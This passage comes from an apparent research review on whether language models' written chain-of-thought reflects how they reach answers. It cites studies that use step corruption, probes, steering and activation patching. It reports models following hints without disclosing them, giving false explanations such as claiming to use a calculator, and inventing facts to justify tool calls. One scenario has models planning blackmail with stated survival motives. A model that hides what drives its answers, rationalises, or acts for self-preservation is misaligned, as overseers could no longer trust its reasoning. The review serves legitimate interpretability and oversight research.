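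| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on the tasks they found harder. But the kind of error also differed, since the GSM8K errors changed a number or an operation while those in the other tasks were false statements in words. Jia and Mu therefore put false statements into GSM8K solutions too, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. When they changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 64.5% of the errors. In a statistical model of all Gemma's results, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation.

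That figure understates how much the kind of error mattered. On the same hard arithmetic problems, Gemma followed only 18.6% of the false statements, so errors in the calculation itself did much more damage. The classification was also imperfect. People checked a random sample and put the share of followed errors on BIG-Bench Hard at 24%, not the 44% recorded for those cases. But the order of the tasks stayed the same, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

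If a model follows an inserted error, that doesn't necessarily mean it needed the original step. Among the MMLU subjects, Gemma followed errors most often on global facts (53.7%) and least often on high-school psychology (7.5%). Questions about global facts mostly require knowledge, not long calculations. Some of the inserted errors were just very confident claims that a wrong option was correct. A model that doesn't know the answer may accept such a claim. This shows that the text can mislead the model, but not that the model was using its written steps to calculate the answer.

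Jia and Mu say that Gemma ignored the errors in 94.5% of GSM8K cases because it could reach the answer without consulting its reasoning. But Sprague and colleagues found that GSM8K is among the tasks where written steps help most. In Jia and Mu's test, Gemma could still write new steps after the error and use those instead.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, removed that opportunity. They corrupted one step, deleted the rest and made the model answer immediately. Instead of checking only whether the answer changed, they measured the model's margin $m$, which is how far its score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the best alternative:

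$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. A negative result means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the corruption.

On GSM8K, the loss was 61.5% for Gemma and 96.7% for Llama. Both models had mostly recovered from errors when they could keep writing. They evidently needed written steps, but not one particular version of them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss came from deleting the later steps rather than from the error.

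Models that needed written steps didn't always follow mistakes in them. The DeepSeek model in Jia and Mu's table had the lowest accuracy on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard but followed far fewer errors than Llama. Jia and Mu suggest that its training for reasoning taught it to check its work. A model can also depend on steps that don't improve its accuracy. In Lanham and colleagues' study, written reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by only one point, but the task had the second-highest scores for dependence.

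The evidence therefore suggests that a model needs its written reasoning as a whole when it can't solve a problem without writing, though any single sentence may be replaceable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

### Does influence fade along the chain?

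Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the chain's length, after which further steps have little effect or a negative one. If that were true in general, users could cut off the last part of the reasoning without losing much.

Ye and colleagues' detailed results vary more. They define the horizon as the step, excluding the first, where corruption does the most damage. It fell at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K, and at step 9 or 11 of 12 on a bracket-matching task. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with made-up words, it fell at step 11 of 16 for Gemma, but at the last step for Llama and DeepSeek-Coder. The actual range is therefore about 62% to 100% of the way through the steps, and in two of the nine cases no later steps remained over which the effect could fade. The models were also small, with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters, and each task had only 100 examples.

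Gemma got 99% of the PrOntoQA puzzles right, but its average NLDD was −52.5, meaning that corrupting and shortening the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues infer that it had already worked out the answer and that the steps were a distraction.

In Jia and Mu's tests, by contrast, Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the reasoning, 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of those three-quarters of the way through. An early error can spread to more later steps, while a late one comes after more correct results. In Ye and colleagues' test, the corrupted step is the last thing the model reads before it answers, which may make late errors more damaging. So which steps seem to matter most depends partly on whether the model can keep writing.

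### Removing steps from current models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models with a method that requires no access to a model's internal values, which let them include commercial models. They removed one sentence at a time from each response and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. They also showed the model each sentence alone, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that produced the original answer. The table gives some of the results on GSM8K.

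| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 93.4% |

Basu and Chakraborty describe the reasoning of most models as decorative and that of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as genuine. But the original question stayed in the prompt, so if GPT-5.4 could solve the problem directly, any sentence would appear sufficient. Removing one sentence also usually leaves the answer stated elsewhere in the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues noticed that the last sentences of their model's reasoning almost always stated the answer, so a model can copy it even if it needed the missing step to solve the problem the first time.

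The high necessity scores may be unreliable for a different reason. On a task with two possible answers, positive and negative, single sentences led o4-mini back to its original answer 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would have matched it about half the time. Most of the responses probably contained no answer that the parser could read. If Basu and Chakraborty counted these as changed answers, o4-mini's necessity score is also too high.

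An error in their analysis shows how large this effect can be. Their first parser for news topics put Claude Opus's necessity at 73%, but the figure fell to 3.5% after they corrected the parser. The gap between o4-mini and GPT-5.4 may still be real, but these numbers don't establish how large it is.

### Which steps change the outcome?

Instead of deleting or corrupting a step, researchers can let the model continue many times from a point just before it and just after it. Du and colleagues did this 50 times at each step and measured how often the model reached the final answer it had originally given. They call the difference the step's advantage:

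$$A = P(\text{same final answer} \mid \text{text including the step}) - P(\text{same final answer} \mid \text{text before it})$$

A step counted as consequential if it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. In the mathematics solutions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model run without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps met this standard. Almost all responses to competition problems contained at least one such step, but fewer responses to the easier GSM8K and MATH500 problems did. This fits the idea that reasoning matters more on hard tasks.

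These steps were hard to recognise by reading them. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and this had no effect on the probability of its final answer. A similar sentence later in the solution, suggesting that one point might be in the wrong place, led to the discovery of a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

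Du and colleagues asked language models to judge which steps mattered, and scored how well each judge ranked consequential steps above the rest. The best judge did better than chance, but on problems from the main datasets its score was only one-ninth of the limit set by measurement noise. Models they trained for the task scored up to 0.30 on solutions with wrong answers, where the limit was about 0.6, and no more than 0.10 on correct solutions, where the limit was between 0.51 and 0.64. Some of the success on solutions with wrong answers may have come from picking the step that stated the answer, which was often the consequential one.

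A step can have no advantage and still be necessary. GPT-3's solution to the juggler problem may have depended on the line that gave the number of golf balls as 8, but if the model would write that line almost every time, writing it barely changes the probability of the final answer. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Their figure of 1.8% therefore measures how often the outcome was still open and a step helped to settle it. The other 98% of the text may still be necessary.

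*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan et al., 2025) comes closer to testing whether a model's answer depends on a sentence's content. It used 100 continuations to compare the final answers when the model wrote a given sentence with those when the model wrote one with a different meaning. The model was typically planning the next stage or backtracking on an earlier one in the sentences that had an unusually large influence. These sentences may contain no calculations, but they determine which calculations follow.

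This comparison is difficult because a model may write the missing idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore tested four reasoning models in the blackmail scenario by generating new text repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a noticeable effect on what they did. Statements that their own survival came first disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision, even though a reader would naturally take survival as the motive.

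### When a hidden cue drives the steps

An answer can depend on written reasoning that leaves out a decisive influence. Macar and colleagues showed this with DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B on 40 multiple-choice questions where the model was more likely to give a wrong answer if a professor suggested it. For each question, they chose a response that followed the suggestion without mentioning it. They then put the opening sentences of that response into a prompt without the suggestion and had the model finish the response 100 times.

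The more of the original reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the suggested answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence caused it. The suggestion had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and when to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a suggestion. The answer depended on this reasoning, since it led the model to the same wrong answer even without the professor's opinion, but a reader would not have learned from it where the bias came from.

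The same can happen when nobody plants a hint. Macar and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B identical CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The names changed which arguments the model tended to write, and some of these arguments, such as the claim that a candidate was overqualified, made rejection more likely. Someone who tested only whether the decision depended on the written arguments would find that it did, and could miss the effect of the name.

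This helps explain why different tests give conflicting results for the same response. Zaman and Srivastava took responses that had followed a hint without mentioning it and replaced the reasoning with three dots, leaving the hint in the prompt. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their comparisons, and 60% in one. The responses whose answers changed passed a test of whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, even though they had failed a test of whether that reasoning mentions the hint.

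The researchers also tried training the models to forget one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether this changed the answers the models gave without written reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the responses they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This standard is lenient, because one such step is enough for the whole response to count as faithful. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Gemma-3-4B depended more on having the text in its context and less on the knowledge it was trained to forget.

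A model can also disclose a cue in its reasoning when that reasoning has no effect on its answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode on, 100 moral questions in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained such a step. In most responses, the cue had effectively settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence mentioning the cue made no measurable difference.

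## What do a model's internal activations show?

Editing the text gives only indirect evidence that a cue settled the answer before the reasoning began, as one usually did in Du and colleagues' moral questions. Researchers who can run a model themselves can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces at each token. These numbers include every intermediate result but are unlabeled, so researchers need tools to interpret them.

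### What each tool can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a simple one for yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning, averaged them separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

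$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Researchers often score such probes by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Ye and colleagues point out that a probe can show that the activations represent some information, but not that the model uses it. If a probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that the probe can't detect.

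Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activations and checking how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction such as $w$. In activation patching, they replace the activations at some position with those from another run. For example, in GPT-3's solution to the juggler problem, they could replace the activations at "8 golf balls" with those from a run where the number was 6. If the answer changed from 4 to 3, the model must have used that number. Damage to the network can also change an answer, so a change to the predicted answer is much better evidence than a change to any other answer.

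Attribution graphs are more ambitious, since they try to trace how a model got from its prompt to a particular output token.

| Tool | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain some information | The model may not use it |
| Steering | Pushing the activations in a direction changes the output | A strong push may disrupt the model or act directly on the answer |
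| Activation patching | The output depends on what the activations at a position represent | Researchers must know where to patch, and other routes may remain |
| Attribution graph | A likely route from prompt to output | It describes an approximation of the model |

### Tracing a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a replacement model that approximates the original with 30 million "features". Each feature is active in relatively few texts, and people can often label it by reading those texts. An attribution graph shows how features influenced each other and the output for a given prompt. The researchers removed the weaker connections, grouped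 similar features by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently made a two-step inference in one forward pass, without writing "Texas". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

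### Explaining an answer afterwards

For 36 + 59, Claude also combined two paths. One estimated the size of the sum. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together, they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process.

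Barez and colleagues class this as a latent shortcut, which makes an explanation incomplete rather than false. That is generous, because Claude left out the estimate and also claimed to have carried a 1. Nothing in the graph supports that claim.

The case is weak evidence about reasoning written before an answer. The researchers asked Claude for an explanation after it had already answered in one word, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer. If Claude had written out the carrying first, it could have used the written digits to produce its answer.

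Explanations that a model gives after answering can also be right. In another example, Claude read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain and abnormal liver tests, and had to name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia had been active before it answered, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model asked about decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis.

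### Reasoning written before the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. In one problem, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the computation.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't work out directly. Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed what looked like a guess, with no sign of a real calculation. The researchers couldn't rule out some computation that their method missed, such as a preference for digits that are common in cosines.

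They then gave Claude the same problem with a remark that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The next step in Claude's solution would be to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, Claude divided the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, and wrote that as the value of the cosine. A reader would see a calculation leading to 4, although Claude had used the 4 to choose the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8.

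When the user suggested different answers to the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at whichever answer the user proposed. When the suggestion changed in the square-root problem, Claude always reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

The final answer may well depend on the invented 0.8, since it follows from multiplying that number by 5, but changing the number wouldn't reveal that Claude had chosen it to fit the hint.

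These examples show what can happen but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. They also had a clear guess about what they would find in the cosine problem. Because the method takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, it can't explain why Claude used the hint at all.

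### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Claude can prepare for a word well before writing it. When it wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. A model might likewise settle on an answer before writing the reasoning for it.

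Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model's activations could predict its decision to call a tool, such as a weather service, before it began reasoning. They trained probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two sets of questions. Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 in three. Prediction became worse early in the reasoning, then recovered to almost perfect by the end. The probes' predictions at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time.

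This could mean that the models had already decided, or that the probe detected a suitable tool among those listed in the prompt. Whether a tool call makes sense depends largely on the prompt, so detecting a suitable tool would predict the decision even if the model hadn't yet made it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering to test whether the direction they found affects the decision. At the strongest settings, with the models reasoning as usual, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the question set and which way it pushed. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool could change the volume. Without steering, Qwen's response was that it couldn't play the song. With steering, its reasoning included the point that the request was about playing music, not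 adjusting the volume, but still ended with the conclusion that it should set the volume to 100.

Such rationalisation was common when steering pushed Qwen towards a tool call. On one question set, two language models classified the responses and gave the same classification to 58 of the reversed decisions. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate a decision made before the reasoning. The researchers found the direction in activations from before the reasoning, but they kept steering while the model reasoned and decided. At the strongest setting, steering also worked better on Qwen with reasoning than without it. On one question set, steering towards a tool call reversed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. Part of the effect may have come through the reasoning, or the longer response may just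 have given the steering more tokens to act on.

### Easy and hard questions

How well a probe predicts the answer depends on the task. Cox and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no questions. They put worked examples in the prompt and applied the probe at the colon after "Let's think step by step". The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model.

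| Task | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Probe's AUC before the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was least accurate on logical deduction, where written steps helped most. It did even worse on this task in the other four models, with AUCs from 0.688 to 0.778. These results are consistent with the models working out more of the answer while writing.

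In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). At successive points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe that read the activations so far, making the model answer immediately, and having another language model, the monitor, read the text and report whether it had indicated an answer yet.

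On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the activations.

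| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the hard questions, the gap almost disappeared for R1, but about half of it remained for GPT-OSS. On MMLU, the probe could read the full R1's answer early, but its accuracy started near chance on a version with 1.5 billion parameters. A small model may have to work through a question that a large model can answer from recall.

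Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing as if it were not. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, a probe of its activations showed over 90% confidence in one option from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction changed when R1 wrote that Python 2 and Python 3 differed.

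The word "performative" suggests pretence, which the evidence doesn't establish. A model can go through the options to check an answer, and the monitor could count an answer only once the text had indicated it. The changes of mind in the text are also a weaker sign of real uncertainty than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, backtracking and similar moments occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but in R1's MMLU responses they made up 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed highly confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise.

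Still, much of the text added little to accuracy. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% confidence threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens.

### Does an early answer make the later steps idle?

Just before a model names an option, its activations must contain that name, so a probe that predicts the final answer may be detecting the upcoming name rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, therefore trained two sets of probes at the same positions, one to predict the next option the model would mention and one to predict its final answer. They used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and examined the token just before the model first named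 a wrong candidate.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time (23.4% by guessing) but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (18.6% by guessing). The probes could read the final answer mainly when the model was about to write it. Their accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after.

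This warning doesn't invalidate the other results. It hardly applies to probes used before the reasoning begins, when the model isn't about to name an answer. Han and colleagues also ran a test much closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, using a reasoning model, MMLU questions and a probe that could draw on all the reasoning so far. In that test, the final answer was much easier to read from the activations than the answer the model would mention next. Han and colleagues don't know which of the differences between their two tests reversed the result.

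Even if a model has an answer at the start, it may still depend on the reasoning steps or change its answer because of them. Cox and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. Their probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's answers to the sports questions with an AUC of 0.956. But when they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis on questions the model had answered correctly, 52% of the answers changed. This was exceptional, since the same edit changed no more than 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

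A model can also abandon an early answer. On the anachronism questions, the probe was almost perfect and writing out steps improved accuracy only slightly. Yet when the researchers substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers.

When Cox and colleagues steered a model towards the wrong answer, it sometimes invented a supporting premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. At other times it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. This suggests that an early leaning towards an answer can shape the reasoning, and can also determine the answer even when the reasoning doesn't support it. But the researchers kept steering while the model produced its answer, so they may have affected the answer directly. In a reasoning model, their steering had little effect, although the probe had some success.

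When researchers can predict a model's answer early from its activations, the reasoning steps that follow may do nothing, may check a guess, or may be how the guess affects the answer. Researchers have to intervene on the steps to tell these possibilities apart.

### Patching the stated steps

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) did this with lookup puzzles about made-up words. Suppose the prompt states that the friend of Dax is Grunkum and the teacher of Grunkum is Velp, and asks for the teacher of Dax's friend. The model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and then answers "Velp". In an altered prompt, Dax's friend is Morrit, whose teacher is Sool. The researchers copy the activations at "Morrit" in the altered run to the position of the model's "Grunkum" in the original run. The step counts as load-bearing only if the model now answers "Sool".

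The real puzzles took two to six lookups. The researchers used only runs where the model had answered correctly in the right format, and they patched one layer at a time. The results below are for Qwen3-4B at layer 8 of 36.

| Intervention | Answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Patching the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patching a random position | 11.3% |
| Patching the fact in the prompt | 83% |
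| Editing the step in the text | 88.2% |

Most of the stated steps therefore affected the answer through their content. The effect disappeared when the researchers patched layer 20 or later, presumably because the model had already passed on the relevant information from the step.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often the answer depends on a reasoning step. On matched steps, the gap was 11.4 percentage points overall. It was largest, at 20.2 points, on the easiest puzzles, which had two lookups, and fell to 6.6 points on puzzles with six.

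The gap may partly reflect the limits of patching. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt changed only 83% of the answers, so patching a step was unlikely to match the 88.2% from text editing. Patching one layer also leaves the original word in the text and in the earlier layers, where the model can still use it. The researchers object that after a text edit, the model may just be rereading its altered transcript. But written steps normally work because the model rereads them, so a model that does this is depending on its steps.

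The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps. Patching changed 54.8% of its answers as predicted, and the rate fell from 68.4% on puzzles with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that a weak model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. Some of the fall may instead come from mistakes after the patch, because the model still has to complete the remaining lookups correctly to reach the predicted answer, and a weak model makes more mistakes along a longer chain.

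The puzzles also make the answer more likely to depend on the written steps, because the model can't have memorised answers about invented words. The result shows that models can use what they write, but R1 may still not need to go through the options three times to define "New World Order".

### Removing shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model draws on the same internal concepts when it answers directly and when it answers after written reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, much like those in an attribution graph. They treated each feature as a concept and found the ones that were active at the answer in both runs. They then removed these from the direct run and measured the loss of probability for the model's answer:

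$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer}) - P(\text{answer without the shared concepts})$$

If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, $\Delta p$ is 0.6. In tests of five models (1.7 to 9 billion parameters) on four question sets, removing the shared concepts lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost no effect. The shared concepts were similarly important in the run with written reasoning.

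Overlap predicted this effect poorly. Cases with high overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have a large $\Delta p$. The effect also varied between layers, by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so a single figure for a model can be misleading.

Wang and colleagues treat a large $\Delta p$ as evidence of faithfulness, but post-hoc rationalisation could also produce one. A model that computes its answer directly and then writes a justification would probably have many of the same concepts active both times it answers. Wang and colleagues also included only questions on which the two answers agreed, which leaves out the cases where reasoning changed the answer. Removing the most strongly active concepts lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared ones, so how strongly the shared concepts are active may explain much of their importance.

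The study gives better evidence that the written reasoning is incomplete. On a question about Chinese folk art, some of the important concepts matched topics in the reasoning, but others didn't appear there. Such omissions needn't mislead a reader, because a good explanation of the answer could leave out a concept like translating Chinese into English, which was one of the shared concepts.

### Large models and open-ended tasks

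Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and questions with a fixed set of answers. Boppana and colleagues studied much larger models, but they only predicted the models' answers and did not change any activations. The interventions on stated steps were done on two small models from the same family. These studies don't show that the results carry over to a long proof or a day's programming, where there is no short list of answers for a probe to choose from.

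Developers have begun to use such tools on their strongest models. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Researchers outside a company usually can't repeat such work because it requires the model's activations, and users of a commercial model receive only text.

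## What makes written reasoning more or less faithful?

Several groups have tried to make written reasoning more trustworthy. Their methods can raise scores on faithfulness tests considerably, but a higher score doesn't always mean a reader learns more about how the model reached its answer. Meanwhile, the strongest models need written steps for fewer problems.

### Splitting the question, or running the steps

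In 2023, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model break a question into parts, answer each part in a separate context, and then combine the answers. For the juggler problem, one part might ask for half of 16 and another for half of 8. If the prompt included a professor's opinion, the model wouldn't see it while answering the parts. But it would see the opinion when splitting the question and combining the answers, so the opinion could still influence those steps. The method also takes more compute, because the model runs separately for each part.

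In the same year, Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a formal version, such as a Python program, which an ordinary solver then ran. The answer must depend on the written steps, because the solver has nothing else to work from. Sprague and colleagues found that this arrangement was usually more accurate than having the model carry out its own plan.

The guarantee covers only the solver's work, because a language model still writes the program. When Claude chose a cosine of 0.8 to fit the user's suggested answer, it could have put the same 0.8 into a program, and a solver would have multiplied it by 5 without error. The method also works only for questions that a program can express.

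### Blocking the route around the reasoning

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, tried to create a similar dependence inside a single language model. Let $z$ be the question, $x$ the written reasoning and $y$ the answer. An ordinary model works like this:

$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z, x)$$

The question appears in the last term, so the model can go straight from the question to the answer. Wang, Yao and colleagues count the process as faithful only if the question affects the answer through the reasoning alone:

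$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid x)$$

They first train the model on ordinary solved questions and three altered versions of them. One version pairs the question with reasoning for a different answer, one adds a misleading cue to the question, and one removes the question. In every case, the correct response is the answer the reasoning supports. On the altered versions, they train the model only to produce the answer, so that it doesn't learn to write the false reasoning.

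The model then writes its answer with its attention to the question blocked. It can still read its own reasoning and, on multiple-choice questions, the options.

To score the result, they combined four tests:

$$G = \sqrt[4]{F \times E \times I \times (1 - D)}$$

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC Easy. $F$ is how often the answer changes when dots replace the reasoning, and $E$ is Lanham and colleagues' early-answering score. $I$ is how often the answer changes when the researchers substitute different reasoning, and $D$ is how often it changes when they keep the reasoning but substitute a different question. A faithful model should have a low $D$.

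| Version | Accuracy | *F* | *E* | *I* | *D* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 0.078 | 0.037 | 0.994 | 0.230 | 0.217 |
| Blocking only | 93.4% | 0.610 | 0.266 | 0.968 | 0.018 | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 0.636 | 0.281 | 0.976 | 0.002 | 0.646 |

Blocking produced nearly all of the gain without any training. The full method had the highest combined score in all 12 pairings of three models and four question sets. Its average accuracy of 74.9% matched that of the strongest rival method in each pairing. It ran about three times as fast as FRODO, an earlier method that uses separate modules for reasoning and answering.

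Part of this improvement follows from the method's design. Llama can answer an easy science question without any reasoning, so replacing the reasoning with dots originally made little difference. Once the model can't look back at the question, the same edit removes most of the information it needs to answer. Its answers now depend more on the written reasoning, but the method does nothing to make that reasoning more complete. A professor's opinion can still bias the steps and, through them, lead the model to the professor's answer.

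The direct route from question to answer also remains partly open. Wang, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the activations at the reasoning tokens still carry information from the question. For true-or-false questions, they also had to leave the statement visible. On StrategyQA, $D$ rose from 0.382 to 0.480 for Llama and from 0.198 to 0.366 for Qwen3-8B, so these models' answers became more sensitive to the question.

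When the researchers trained models on one question set and tested them on another, CASE averaged 0.650, while three other training methods averaged between 0.310 and 0.365, no better than the untrained models' 0.366. CASE probably did better in large part because the blocking works the same way on any question set.

### Teaching models to ignore cues or admit them

Another approach is to train a model so that irrelevant cues no longer change its answers. Pres and colleagues treat this as one case of a general rule:

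$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $g$ adds a cue that shouldn't matter, such as the user's opinion, and $f$ gives the model's answer. Chua and colleagues train models towards this kind of consistency. If the training succeeds, the cue no longer influences the answer, so the reasoning can't omit that influence.

The hint test could miss this improvement. Suppose a model follows 40% of hints before training and 4% afterwards, and in both cases mentions half of the hints it follows. Its disclosure rate stays at 50%, even though the share of all answers influenced by an unmentioned hint falls from 20% to 2%. The main limitation of the training is that researchers must know which cues to train against. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

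Turpin and colleagues instead trained models to acknowledge cues that had influenced them. This addresses completeness directly, but a model could learn to mention every cue it sees, including those it didn't follow. Its disclosure rate would then rise even though some of its disclosures were false. A convincing test would therefore have to include cues that don't change the answer and kinds of cue the model never saw in training.

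### Rewarding steps that matter

Asking for more faithful reasoning in the prompt doesn't seem to work. Basu and Chakraborty had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and told it to explain why each of its steps was necessary. It wrote more steps, 17.6 instead of 12.3 on average, but the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A different prompt raised this share from 11.9% to 20.6% but reduced accuracy from 95% to 76%.

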